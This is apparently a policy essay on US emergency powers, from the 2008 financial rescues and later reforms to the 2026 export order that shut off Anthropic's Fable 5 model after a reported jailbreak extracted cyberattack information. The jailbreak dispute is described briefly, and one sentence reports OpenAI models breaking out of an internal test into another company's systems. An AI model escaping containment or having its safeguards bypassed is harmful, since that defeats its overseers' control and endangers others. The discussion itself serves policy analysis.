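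Davidoff and Zaring's account helps explain why AIG's terms were so harsh. AIG had no other lender, so the Fed could demand almost anything. The account also explains why Lehman's fate depended so heavily on Barclays. But it doesn't explain why the Fed would rescue AIG without a private buyer but not Lehman.

So officials seem to have chosen which firms to save mainly on other grounds, but the law still affected how they carried out the rescues. The Fed structured the AIG rescue as a secured loan and had a trust hold the shares for the Treasury's benefit. It would have had little reason to do either if the statute had not constrained it.

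The law restrained officials most when they lacked a power altogether and least when the legal test depended on their own judgment. Before October 2008, the Treasury could not buy shares in banks, and no creative reading of section 13(3) would have given it the money. The requirement that a loan be secured "to the satisfaction" of the lending Reserve Bank, by contrast, left that judgment to the Reserve Bank itself.

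### Wider powers or more accountability

Geithner believed that public support would follow if officials stopped the panic. He wrote that in a financial crisis, what feels fair is the opposite of what produces a fair outcome. Wallach partly agrees, on the grounds that people care more about results than procedures in the long run. But the polls show little sign that success brought support. The panic ended and most banks repaid the government, yet the public was still hostile in 2010, and many people still felt in 2015 that the benefits had gone to others. Geithner's defenders could fairly answer that most people never experienced the rescues as a success because the recovery was so slow.

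Posner wants Congress to grant wider emergency powers, while Wallach wants officials to work harder to earn public consent, even when doing so distracts them from the panic. He recommends that they record the reasons for important decisions and explain them to the public, and that special bodies check how they use the money. He also wants Congress to set firm outer limits, such as a cap on total commitments or a list of things officials may not do.

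Within those limits, he proposes an "accountable slush fund" of money that the government saves in advance. In a declared emergency, senior officials could use it almost as they wished but would face stricter scrutiny afterward.

Zaring, who reviewed Wallach in The New Rambler, thinks this fund has little connection to Wallach's account of legitimacy. He also doubts that anyone could use that account in the next crisis, because it doesn't explain how to weigh law, votes, trust and accountability against one another. The fund would solve a shortage of money, but that shortage did not cause the refusal to lend to Lehman or the anger over AIG's bonuses. Lenders would also know in advance that rescue money was available, which could add to moral hazard.

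## How Congress rewrote the powers, and how they were used again

Congress responded to anger over the rescues by narrowing the powers used to carry them out. It made one change in the TARP law of October 2008 and most of the others in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial regulation law that President Obama signed in July 2010. According to the Congressional Research Service, the aim was to stop the Fed from bailing out failing firms while still letting it support whole markets.

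| What happened in 2008 | The rule since then | Possible today? |
|---|---|---|
| The Fed lent to rescue Bear Stearns and AIG | Section 13(3) loans must go through a broad-based facility that the Treasury Secretary approves | No |
| The Fed lent to investment banks as a class and bought commercial paper | The same rule, with at least five eligible firms and no insolvent borrowers | Yes |
| The Treasury used the Exchange Stabilization Fund (ESF) to guarantee money market funds | Congress banned new guarantees of this kind in October 2008 | No |
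| The FDIC guaranteed new debt across the banking system | Congress must first pass a joint resolution | Only after a vote |
| The FDIC agreed to help Citigroup buy Wachovia's bank, which was still open | The systemic risk exception covers only banks that the FDIC has taken over | Only once the bank has failed |
| The Treasury bought bank shares through TARP | TARP's buying power expired in 2010 | Only with a new law |
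| Lehman's parent company went into ordinary bankruptcy | The FDIC can wind down a failing financial company under the Orderly Liquidation Authority (OLA) | There is now an alternative |

### What counts as a broad-based facility

Section 13(3), as the Federal Reserve publishes it today, still requires loans to be "secured to the satisfaction of the Federal Reserve bank". But the Reserve Bank must now assign a value to all collateral, and the Fed's procedures must ensure that the security is "sufficient to protect taxpayers from losses".

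Congress did not say how many borrowers a program needs to count as broad-based. The Fed's 2013 draft rule mostly repeated the statute, and critics pointed out that officials could get around the requirement by putting two failing firms into one program. Senators David Vitter and Elizabeth Warren proposed a stricter law. JD Supra's *Federal Reserve Announces Final Rule on Emergency Lending* reports that some commentators thought the Fed tightened its rule because of this political pressure.

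The final rule, which the Federal Reserve (2015) published that December, sets three conditions. A program must supply cash to an identifiable market or part of the financial system, at least five firms must be eligible, and the Fed must not design the program to save specific companies from bankruptcy. A program for six failing firms would therefore break the rule even though it meets the minimum of five. The Fed gave the Bear Stearns and AIG loans as examples of what it could no longer do, and the Primary Dealer Credit Facility (PDCF) as an example of what it still could.

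The condition about design depends on officials' purpose, which is hard to check. Suppose one of eight investment banks is close to failure and the Fed opens an overnight lending program for all eight. Critics could say the Fed wants to save the weak one, but the Fed writes the program's official purpose. Jeb Hensarling, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, complained that the rule left "the door wide open to future taxpayer-funded bailouts", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Emergency Lending*.

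The solvency test is also less strict than it sounds. Under the statute, a firm counts as insolvent if it is already in bankruptcy or a similar proceeding, which Lehman's parent was not on the Sunday before it filed. The 2015 rule adds firms that have generally failed to pay undisputed debts over the previous 90 days, but Lehman had been paying its debts. The overnight PDCF loans that Ball thinks could have kept Lehman open might therefore still be lawful, unless the Fed found the firm insolvent on other evidence, which the rule also allows.

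Other parts of the rule have more force. A healthy firm cannot borrow to pass the money to an insolvent one. Programs end after a year unless five Board members and the Treasury Secretary agree to renew them. Borrowers must pay a penalty rate, which is higher than the market rate in normal times. The Federal Reserve (2015) described charging such a rate as its existing practice. Dodd-Frank also requires the Fed to publish borrowers' names a year after a program closes. The Congressional Research Service warns that this may scare off the firms a program is meant to help.

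One commenter on the draft suggested that the Fed also seek a joint resolution of Congress when it set up an emergency program. The Fed declined, noting that Congress had imposed this requirement on the FDIC but not on the Fed.

### A vote before the FDIC guarantees bank debt

The FDIC's procedure, in the U.S. Code's *Federal Reserve System Provisions* (2023), has four steps:

1. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Fed's find that a "liquidity event" exists, roughly meaning that financial firms in general can no longer sell assets or borrow on anything like normal terms.
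2. The Treasury Secretary consents in writing and, after consulting the President, sets a maximum amount.
3. The President sends Congress a plan and asks for approval.
4. Both chambers pass a joint resolution. The Senate can take it up from the fourth day after the request and may debate it for no more than ten hours, so opponents cannot block it by talking.

The guarantee may cover solvent banks, their parent companies and other affiliates. GAO had questioned whether the FDIC had the legal authority to help parents and affiliates in 2008. Congress later gave the FDIC that authority, but made the whole program depend on a vote.

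Four days is too long for some runs, such as the one on money market funds in September 2008. The market for bank debt froze more slowly, and the FDIC announced its guarantee a month after Lehman failed, so a few days' wait for Congress would probably have been bearable. A failed vote would be more dangerous than a delay, because everyone would have learned from the request that officials think banks are in trouble. The law sets no comparable timetable for the House, which voted down the TARP bill in 2008.

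### Liquidation in place of rescue

Dodd-Frank created the Orderly Liquidation Authority (OLA) as a substitute for loans like those to Bear Stearns and AIG. For most firms, two-thirds of the Fed's Board and two-thirds of the FDIC's must recommend a takeover, and the Treasury Secretary decides after consulting the President. If the company's directors object, a federal court in Washington has 24 hours to review the decision, and the takeover goes ahead if the court does not rule in time.

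The FDIC can then move the useful parts of the business into a temporary company and borrow from the Treasury to keep it running. Shareholders take losses first and creditors next, and the FDIC must close the old firm. If the assets do not raise enough to repay the Treasury, the FDIC must collect the rest from creditors who received extra payments and from other large financial companies. In 2008 these powers might have let officials keep much of Lehman trading on Monday without a buyer, although British authorities could still have closed the London unit.

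Critics call the procedure a disguised bailout, because the FDIC may pay some creditors more than others of the same rank to keep the business going. The favored creditors would probably include the short-term lenders who are quickest to withdraw their money. Nobody knows how the FDIC would use this discretion, because the government did not use the OLA in either of the financial emergencies that followed, in 2020 and 2023.

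### 2020: new money and suspended limits

In March 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic set off another run on money market funds and froze the markets in which companies borrow. The Fed opened six facilities under section 13(3) that month. Four were modeled closely on programs from 2008. The other two, which had no counterpart in 2008, bought corporate bonds through a special purpose vehicle (SPV) that borrowed from the Fed. Dodd-Frank had restricted which firms the Fed could help, but it did not limit the size of the markets the Fed could support.

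The Treasury pledged $10 billion from the ESF to each facility except the one for primary dealers. Suppose a vehicle buys bonds with $10 billion from the Treasury and $90 billion borrowed from the Fed. If the bonds lose 8% of their value, the Treasury loses $8 billion and the Fed loses nothing. If they lose 15%, the Treasury loses its whole $10 billion and the Fed loses $5 billion.

The Treasury was taking the first losses, as JPMorgan had done in Maiden Lane. This made the Fed's own loans much safer, but the statute requires security that protects taxpayers, and the Treasury's $10 billion was public money too. The Congressional Research Service likewise notes that the federal government would still bear these losses.

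One Fed facility lent banks money to buy assets from money market funds. The ban stopped the Treasury from guaranteeing the funds themselves, but not from covering the Fed's losses on assets the funds had sold. The Fed announced this facility before Congress changed the ban, so officials had already found another way to support the funds.

On March 27 Congress passed the CARES Act, a large pandemic relief law. It gave the ESF $500 billion, most of it available to back Fed lending. According to the U.S. Code's *Exchange Stabilization Fund reimbursement*, it also suspended the ban on money fund guarantees until the end of the year. The act approved an FDIC debt guarantee in advance for the same period. Congress limited any money fund guarantee to what investors held the day before its announcement and required the FDIC's program to have a maximum amount, but the agencies used neither power.

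The results were mostly good for the Treasury, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund* (2026). The fund made $215 billion available to back Fed facilities. By February 2026, all of the facilities had returned a profit except one for small and midsize businesses, which could still lose money. Direct loans to airlines and firms important to national security did worse, with 12 of 35 borrowers in default.

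In November 2020 Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin used his office's new veto to refuse to extend the facilities that relied on the new money, although the Fed said publicly that it wanted to keep them open. Congress took back $429 billion of the $500 billion soon afterward.

People who favor narrow powers can fairly point out that in 2020 the Fed acted at once under the new rules and Congress followed within days. But this is weak evidence that Congress would move as fast to help banks whose own bad loans had caused a panic, because nobody blamed bankers for the virus and the law it passed also sent money to households and small businesses.

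### 2023: a rescue over a weekend

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. More than 90% of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion. Regulators closed the bank the next day and closed Signature Bank in New York on Sunday, March 12.

That evening the Treasury, the Fed and the FDIC announced that depositors at both banks would get all their money. The Fed and FDIC boards had recommended using the systemic risk exception, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen had approved it after consulting President Biden. This required no creative reading of the law, since the FDIC had already taken over both banks. The harder question was whether their failure threatened the financial system. Silicon Valley Bank was only the sixteenth-largest bank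 in the country, but depositors had begun to move their money out of other regional banks.

Shareholders and some bondholders received no protection. In November 2023 the FDIC estimated that covering the uninsured deposits had cost about $16 billion, which it recovered through a charge on other banks. Dodd-Frank had not ended rescues of individual firms' creditors, since large depositors lost nothing, even though many were companies that could have checked the bank's accounts.

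The Fed also opened the Bank Term Funding Program, which offered loans of up to a year to any insured bank or credit union. It took government-backed bonds as collateral and valued them at face value. The program would lend $100 against a bond with a face value of $100, even if the bond would sell for only $85. A private lender would lend less than $85 against the same bond. If the bank failed and the Fed had to sell the bond, the sale would fall $15 short of the loan. The Treasury pledged up to $25 billion from the ESF against such losses.

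Valuing the bonds at $100 is hard to reconcile with a law that requires Reserve Banks to value collateral using sound risk management. The Fed could answer that the bonds would eventually pay $100 and that it also had a claim on the borrower's other assets. It had defended Maiden Lane in a similar way, and the argument is stronger here because government-backed bonds carry almost no risk of default. But a bank that had to borrow at 5% to hold bonds paying 2% would lose money every year it waited. The $100 valuation also helped banks that might have been insolvent at market prices.

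Under the 2015 rule, the program's interest rate should discourage borrowing once markets recover. By the end of 2023, however, banks could profit by borrowing from the program and leaving the cash on deposit at the Fed. The Fed ended this opportunity in January 2024 and stopped making new loans through the program in March.

Depositors at other regional banks could not be sure that the government would treat them the same way. Some bankers asked for a guarantee of all deposits. The FDIC had no clear power to give one, and even its fast-track procedure for getting approval from Congress covers only bank debt and checking accounts that pay no interest. The administration did not ask Congress for a wider guarantee. First Republic Bank kept losing deposits and failed on May 1. A general guarantee might have saved it, but would also have protected every large depositor in the country.

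### Argentina and the yen

Congress left the ESF almost untouched. Its ban covers guarantees for money market funds and nothing else.

On October 9, 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on X that the Treasury would buy up to $20 billion of Argentine pesos with dollars from the ESF. Argentina's government was struggling to keep the peso from falling before elections on October 26. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Financial Support to Argentina* (2025) notes that President Trump appeared to make the help depend on a good result for President Javier Milei's party. Argentina drew $2.5 billion in October and repaid it in December.

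The legal basis was much firmer than it had been for the 2008 guarantee, because the statute explicitly allows the Secretary to deal in foreign exchange. But this time there was an outcry. House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025) questioned the legality and prudence of helping a foreign country during a government shutdown. A letter published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee argued that the Treasury had to give Congress the terms and cited a report that the agreement was classified. In mid-December two senators complained that the administration had still not briefed Congress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Democrats Ask Bessent for Details on Argentina Swap Line* (2025).

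They had good grounds for complaint. The full $20 billion would have used more than half of the ESF's liquid assets, which stood at about $35 billion in September 2025. Argentina has defaulted nine times, and its earlier crises had generally not spread to the United States. The Treasury was repaid, but outsiders cannot tell whether it charged enough for the risk without seeing the terms.

The ESF's next large use was closer to its original purpose. On July 31, 2026, the Treasury bought yen alongside the Japanese government, the two countries' first joint purchase of yen since 1998. According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the New York Fed sold euros for the ESF to pay for the yen. The Treasury has not said how much it spent, and the only public figure, $5 billion to $10 billion, comes from a photograph of what looks like Bessent's notepad.

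Bessent then urged the Fed to raise the $60 billion limit on what each foreign authority can borrow from it against US government bonds, so that Japan could get more dollars. The Treasury could have provided dollars through the ESF, but Hindustan Times' *Why Bessent Is Leaning on the Fed* explains that this would have been more visible and more limited. Money, Banking and Financial Markets' *The FIMA Cap and the Fed's Balance Sheet* (2026) objects that a higher limit would give a foreign government short-term control over the size of the Fed's balance sheet.

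Members of Congress have introduced bills to bar the use of the ESF for Argentina or to redirect the money. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed a cap on the fund and a requirement for congressional approval as options Congress might consider.

### Broad or narrow standing powers

In a 2018 article, Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson argued that Congress had taken away powers critical to stopping the panic, including the FDIC's broad guarantees of bank debt and the Treasury's guarantee of money funds. Alvarez and colleagues agree. They say that new powers granted during a crisis usually come too late, that early action costs less, and that a government with a power can still choose not to use it.

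But Bernanke accepts one of the limits. The Congressional Research Service quotes him as saying that the OLA made the Fed's loans to single firms unnecessary and that Congress had "appropriately" ended them. His complaint is mainly about tools for whole markets.

Defenders of the limits reply that a power to rescue firms creates moral hazard even when nobody uses it. They add that officials who have to ask Congress must explain themselves to people who can refuse. The prices of large banks' debt give the moral hazard argument some support. Berndt and her colleagues found that lenders expected rescues less after the crisis, although Lehman's failure may explain part of the change. The 2023 rescue probably raised expectations again, at least among large depositors.

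The House passed bills in two successive Congresses to restrict section 13(3) further. Yellen, who then chaired the Fed, said such limits would "essentially repeal the Federal Reserve's remaining ability to act in a crisis". Her successor, Jerome Powell, also opposed them.

The episodes of 2020 and 2023 weaken the claim that Congress removed essential tools. In 2020 the Fed supported money market funds without a guarantee, and the FDIC did not use the debt guarantee that Congress had approved. In 2023 officials protected depositors within three days of the run. But they did so partly by reading the remaining limits generously, especially on collateral, so the record also gives little support to the idea that narrow powers constrain officials.

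Requiring a congressional vote makes most sense for guarantees of bank debt, where officials are likely to have several days to act. It makes less sense for runs on deposits or money funds. For those, the time-limited approval in the CARES Act is a reasonable compromise if Congress can agree on such an approval before the run starts.

Neither episode tested whether the Orderly Liquidation Authority (OLA) could replace the single-firm loans that Congress ended, because no large nonbank like Lehman or AIG was failing. If one failed, and officials doubted over a weekend that the OLA would work, the Fed could no longer lawfully lend to it as it lent to AIG.

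## Emergency action against a dangerous AI model: the 2026 cases

Congress rewrote its emergency laws for finance after 2008, but by December 2026 it had not passed a law letting federal officials order a company to withdraw a dangerous AI model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department instead used an export law to order Anthropic to keep its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals. Within hours, Anthropic had switched both models off for every customer worldwide.

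Mythos 5 is the underlying model, and Fable 5 is the version Anthropic released to the public, with safeguards against misuse such as hacking. A jailbreak is a way around such safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden answers, while a narrow one works only for particular requests.

### Eighteen days in June

According to press reports compiled in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials on Thursday, June 11, that Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks out of Fable 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow.

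At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that a named export now needs a license. The requirement covered foreigners abroad and in the United States, including some of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down.

Much of what the public knows about those two days comes from unnamed sources or from one side:

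| Claim | Who made it | What others said |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon found the jailbreak | Unnamed sources in several news outlets | White House adviser David Sacks said publicly that a trusted partner had found it; Amazon would not discuss details |
| A China-linked group had already used it | Unnamed sources in Semafor | Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access |
| Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | Sacks, publicly | Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding |
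| Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate | Unnamed White House officials in Politico | An unnamed source close to Anthropic said it had 90 minutes and no earlier word of a security threat |

Hours of calls could have ended in a 90-minute deadline, so the two accounts of Friday may both be partly true.

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the order in a second letter. He found that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Those partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees no longer needed a license, but Fable 5 stayed off.

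Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic said Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day. He cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In return, Anthropic had accepted conditions that included proactive work on security, according to a letter seen by Reuters and described by DW. Outsiders cannot tell whether the models had become safer or officials had reassessed the danger.

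### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The government feared that a jailbroken Fable 5 would give users the hacking capabilities of Mythos 5, which reportedly include finding unknown software flaws and writing working code to exploit them. Sacks said the administration had acted reluctantly and hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable 5 could return.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass.

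Anthropic added that the American and British governments and several private groups had helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before release. None of the testers had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no company can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule that one narrow bypass justifies a recall would stop nearly all new releases.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this account, but others shared its doubts. More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. But Anthropic also expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, so officials who thought the first bypass was a step toward one had a reason to act early.

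The two sides may also have been applying different tests. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes a test of added risk from a test of capability. Suppose hackers can already find 95 of 100 flaws in a program with public models, and Fable 5 would find all 100. Under the first test, officials ask how much harm the other five flaws could do. Under the second, they restrict Fable 5 because it can find flaws at all, even if public models can find most of the same ones.

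Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the capability test too easily, because a government cannot take a capability back once it has spread. But that test would cover almost every advanced model, and Commerce restricted only Anthropic's. An administration official told Axios that other models had not reached the level of Mythos, which sounds more like the first test. If that was the standard, the important question was whether the jailbreak gave users anything they could not get from GPT-5.5. The government has not published its evidence on that question.

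### The two legal grounds

Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, identify two grounds in the June 12 letter.

The first is section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes Commerce to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An advanced AI model is a natural candidate, and the word "interim" suggests that Congress expected some controls to be imposed quickly. But four members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), two from each party, pointed out that the same section requires public notice and consultation between agencies before Commerce identifies a technology for control, and asked whether the department had done this. Commerce can hardly have completed a public process for these two models in the day after Jassy's reported warning.

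The second ground is section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for seeing such a risk, but they found no precedent for applying the section to every foreign person in every country.

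Commerce could defend that breadth by arguing that a user in Canada might be fronting for someone in China and that Anthropic could not check. That argument is reasonable for anonymous customers, but it does not explain why the letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, whose identities the company knew. Lutnick exempted those employees two weeks later, which suggests that the first letter was broader than necessary.

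### Is using a model an export?

Both grounds apply only if Commerce was controlling an export, and export law covers more than shipments of goods. If a Canadian engineer reads controlled blueprints in a California office, the law can treat this as a "deemed export" to Canada.

A person who uses Fable 5 sends a request to Anthropic's servers, where the model runs, and gets back an answer. The model's weights, the numbers that someone would need to run it elsewhere, stay on those servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's export bureau issued opinions saying that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown's lawyers report that companies rely on these opinions and that the bureau still posts them on its website.

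The proposed Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department power over remote access. The bill suggests that some members of Congress thought the department lacked this power, although legislators sometimes propose a bill just to settle a doubt.

The government's best reply is that a model's answer can be dangerous technology. If Fable 5 writes working attack code for a foreign user, he ends up with the same thing as if someone had emailed him the code. That could justify controlling such answers, but the letter stopped every use of the model, including harmless ones.

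Commerce's reading is therefore weaker than the Treasury's 2008 reading of the exchange-rate law, which stretched vague wording. Commerce contradicted its own published opinions, and did so in a private letter to one company.

The purpose of the order is in doubt too. Backlist's *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga* reproduces a reporter's post that says Amodei told Lutnick a ban on foreign use would mean taking the model down altogether, and that Lutnick replied, "That's the point." Nobody has confirmed the exchange. If it is accurate, Commerce used a restriction on foreigners to stop Americans from using the model as well.

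### What a court could decide

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23. The small company, which had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, claimed that the order went beyond the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

Legion had a good argument that it could sue, because it had lost a service it had a contract to use. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections that let judges overturn arbitrary decisions. A challenger can therefore mainly claim that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the statute. The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of a law may not help, because it rested on the Administrative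 Procedure Act.

Legion's claim is the kind that remains. But Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so the government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. The Supreme Court disposed of the Chrysler case on that ground in 2009.

### The Pentagon and supply chain risk

The export order came during an older dispute in which the government had almost the opposite complaint. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, thought Anthropic's Claude models had too many restrictions.

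Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI company to put models on classified government networks. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use" of it. On February 27, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth issued a formal determination on March 3, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

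Hegseth found an "urgent national security interest" that required immediate action. Yet the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and the military kept using Claude, including to choose targets in Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. The long deadline weakens the claim that there was no time to hear Anthropic first, even though a large organization cannot replace software overnight.

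The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court:

- Section 3252 of the military code concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that this does not describe a supplier that openly enforces limits in its contract. Her order, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), says of the government's evidence, "The record is slim." She also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its public criticism.
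- Section 4713 of the procurement code concerns the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the company's motive.

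Katsas's point about "any person" was fair, because the phrase is much broader than "an adversary". He also thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defense system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson said in dissent that Congress was thinking of threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

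Henderson's reading of the law is better. The list around a general phrase should limit its meaning, as with "financial institution" in the TARP law, and the items before "otherwise manipulate" mostly describe hostile acts. A buyer who thinks a product is too restricted can also stop buying it, but the designation keeps other companies from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

Judge Lin's injunction and the appeals court's ruling are both in force, so the designation stands under one law and is void under the other. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider on October 13. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

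Officials may also have threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, but this is unconfirmed. The 1950 act lets the President require companies to fill defense orders ahead of other work. The Pentagon would have had trouble explaining why it was forcing a company to supply a product that it also called a security risk. It is also doubtful that the power to prioritize orders includes the power to make a company retrain its product. Neither of the March designations relied on the act.

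### What procedure exists now

Ten days before the Fable 5 order, President Trump had created a review process for new models through Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft of the order would have allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

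The executive order's process is voluntary, and under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing" of new models. The June 12 letter imposed a license requirement without violating the order, because Section 3(c) limits only what that section authorizes and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. A company could therefore follow the voluntary process and still receive an is-informed letter the day after releasing its model.

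Companies may also find it hard to refuse a voluntary request. On June 26, while Fable 5 was still off, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration. Five Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the administration on August 3 to ask what legal authority it has for changes it requests informally, especially if it mentions export controls as the alternative. They also asked how a company can appeal, and called for a statute.

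On September 29, leading technology companies signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their systems from hacking in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The accord is voluntary, so it gives officials no new power to stop a model.

On October 4, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force will review how agencies learn of AI hacks and jailbreaks and how they could respond better, including by using powers they already have, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Its report is due by the start of February 2027.

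Two House bills would create an explicit emergency power. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the act covers models whose computing would cost more than $100 million and which bring in at least $500 million a year. The Homeland Security Secretary could issue emergency orders after certain incidents, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown or unintended AI conduct causing ten deaths. Each order would have to be proportionate, so officials might disable one capability before shutting down a whole model.

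That rule would have been useful in June, when Commerce might have asked Anthropic to disable only Fable 5's coding functions. But the Kill Switch Act might not have applied, because the incidents it lists mostly involve a model escaping human control, whereas the June dispute was about people misusing one. The act also excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That exclusion could leave out the event that prompted the bill, in which OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

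Neither bill had passed by the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Kill Switch Act was in committee and that one of the FRONTIER Act's two main sponsors was rewriting it without the other's agreement. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January, so the bills' prospects may change. Until a bill passes, officials who want to stop a model quickly have the same export letter they used in June.

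### Comparison with 2008

| | 2008 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed statute | The Treasury guaranteed money market funds under a law on exchange rates | Commerce shut down a domestic service under a law on exports |
| Speed | The Fed lent to Bear Stearns the morning after learning it was out of cash | Commerce acted about a day after Amazon's reported warning |
| Private evidence | Officials never published an estimate of Lehman's collateral | The letter gave no details of the security concern |
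| One named firm | The Fed refused Lehman and rescued AIG in the same week | The letter covered Anthropic and none of its rivals |
| Compliance before review | AIG's shareholders sued after the rescue and lost on appeal | Anthropic complied within hours, and the order ended after 18 days |

The urgency had different causes. Bear Stearns' lenders were going to withdraw their funding on Friday morning whether or not officials were ready. Nobody has shown what would have happened if Commerce had waited until Monday and examined the jailbreak with Anthropic over the weekend. If a China-linked group was already using it, even a short delay was risky, but that claim still rests on unnamed sources.

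In 2008 the government was mostly offering money, which a firm could in principle refuse, whereas Anthropic could not refuse a license requirement. Needing money also limited officials in 2008, because they had to go to Congress for TARP. A ban costs the Treasury almost nothing, so officials can impose one without going to Congress.

A ban is easier to reverse than a bankruptcy. Anthropic's customers regained access to Fable 5 in less than three weeks, while nobody could restore Lehman after it failed. The interruption still did some harm. A British member of Parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using the model. The five senators warned that customers who fear another sudden shutdown may switch to Chinese models. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a research group, worried that AI companies would become less open with the government, which would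 leave officials with worse information in the next emergency.

The government and Anthropic also disagreed about whether there was an emergency. In September 2008 nobody doubted that Lehman faced a run, but in June 2026 the two sides seem to have examined the same jailbreak and differed on whether it was dangerous. Later events may not settle the dispute. The Fed's forecasts about its loans could be checked by whether borrowers repaid. A ban is harder to check, because if no attack follows, officials can say the ban worked and the company can say there was never any danger. Outsiders could judge better if Commerce published the technical evaluations that the House members asked for.

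## Rescue of a failing AI company: powers and proposals

The June 2026 order stopped an AI company from selling a product. Officials would face the opposite problem if a leading AI company ran out of money. Washington has argued about that possibility since November 5, 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested in an interview that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would let lenders finance chips for data centers. She answered "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment.

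### The bailout debate

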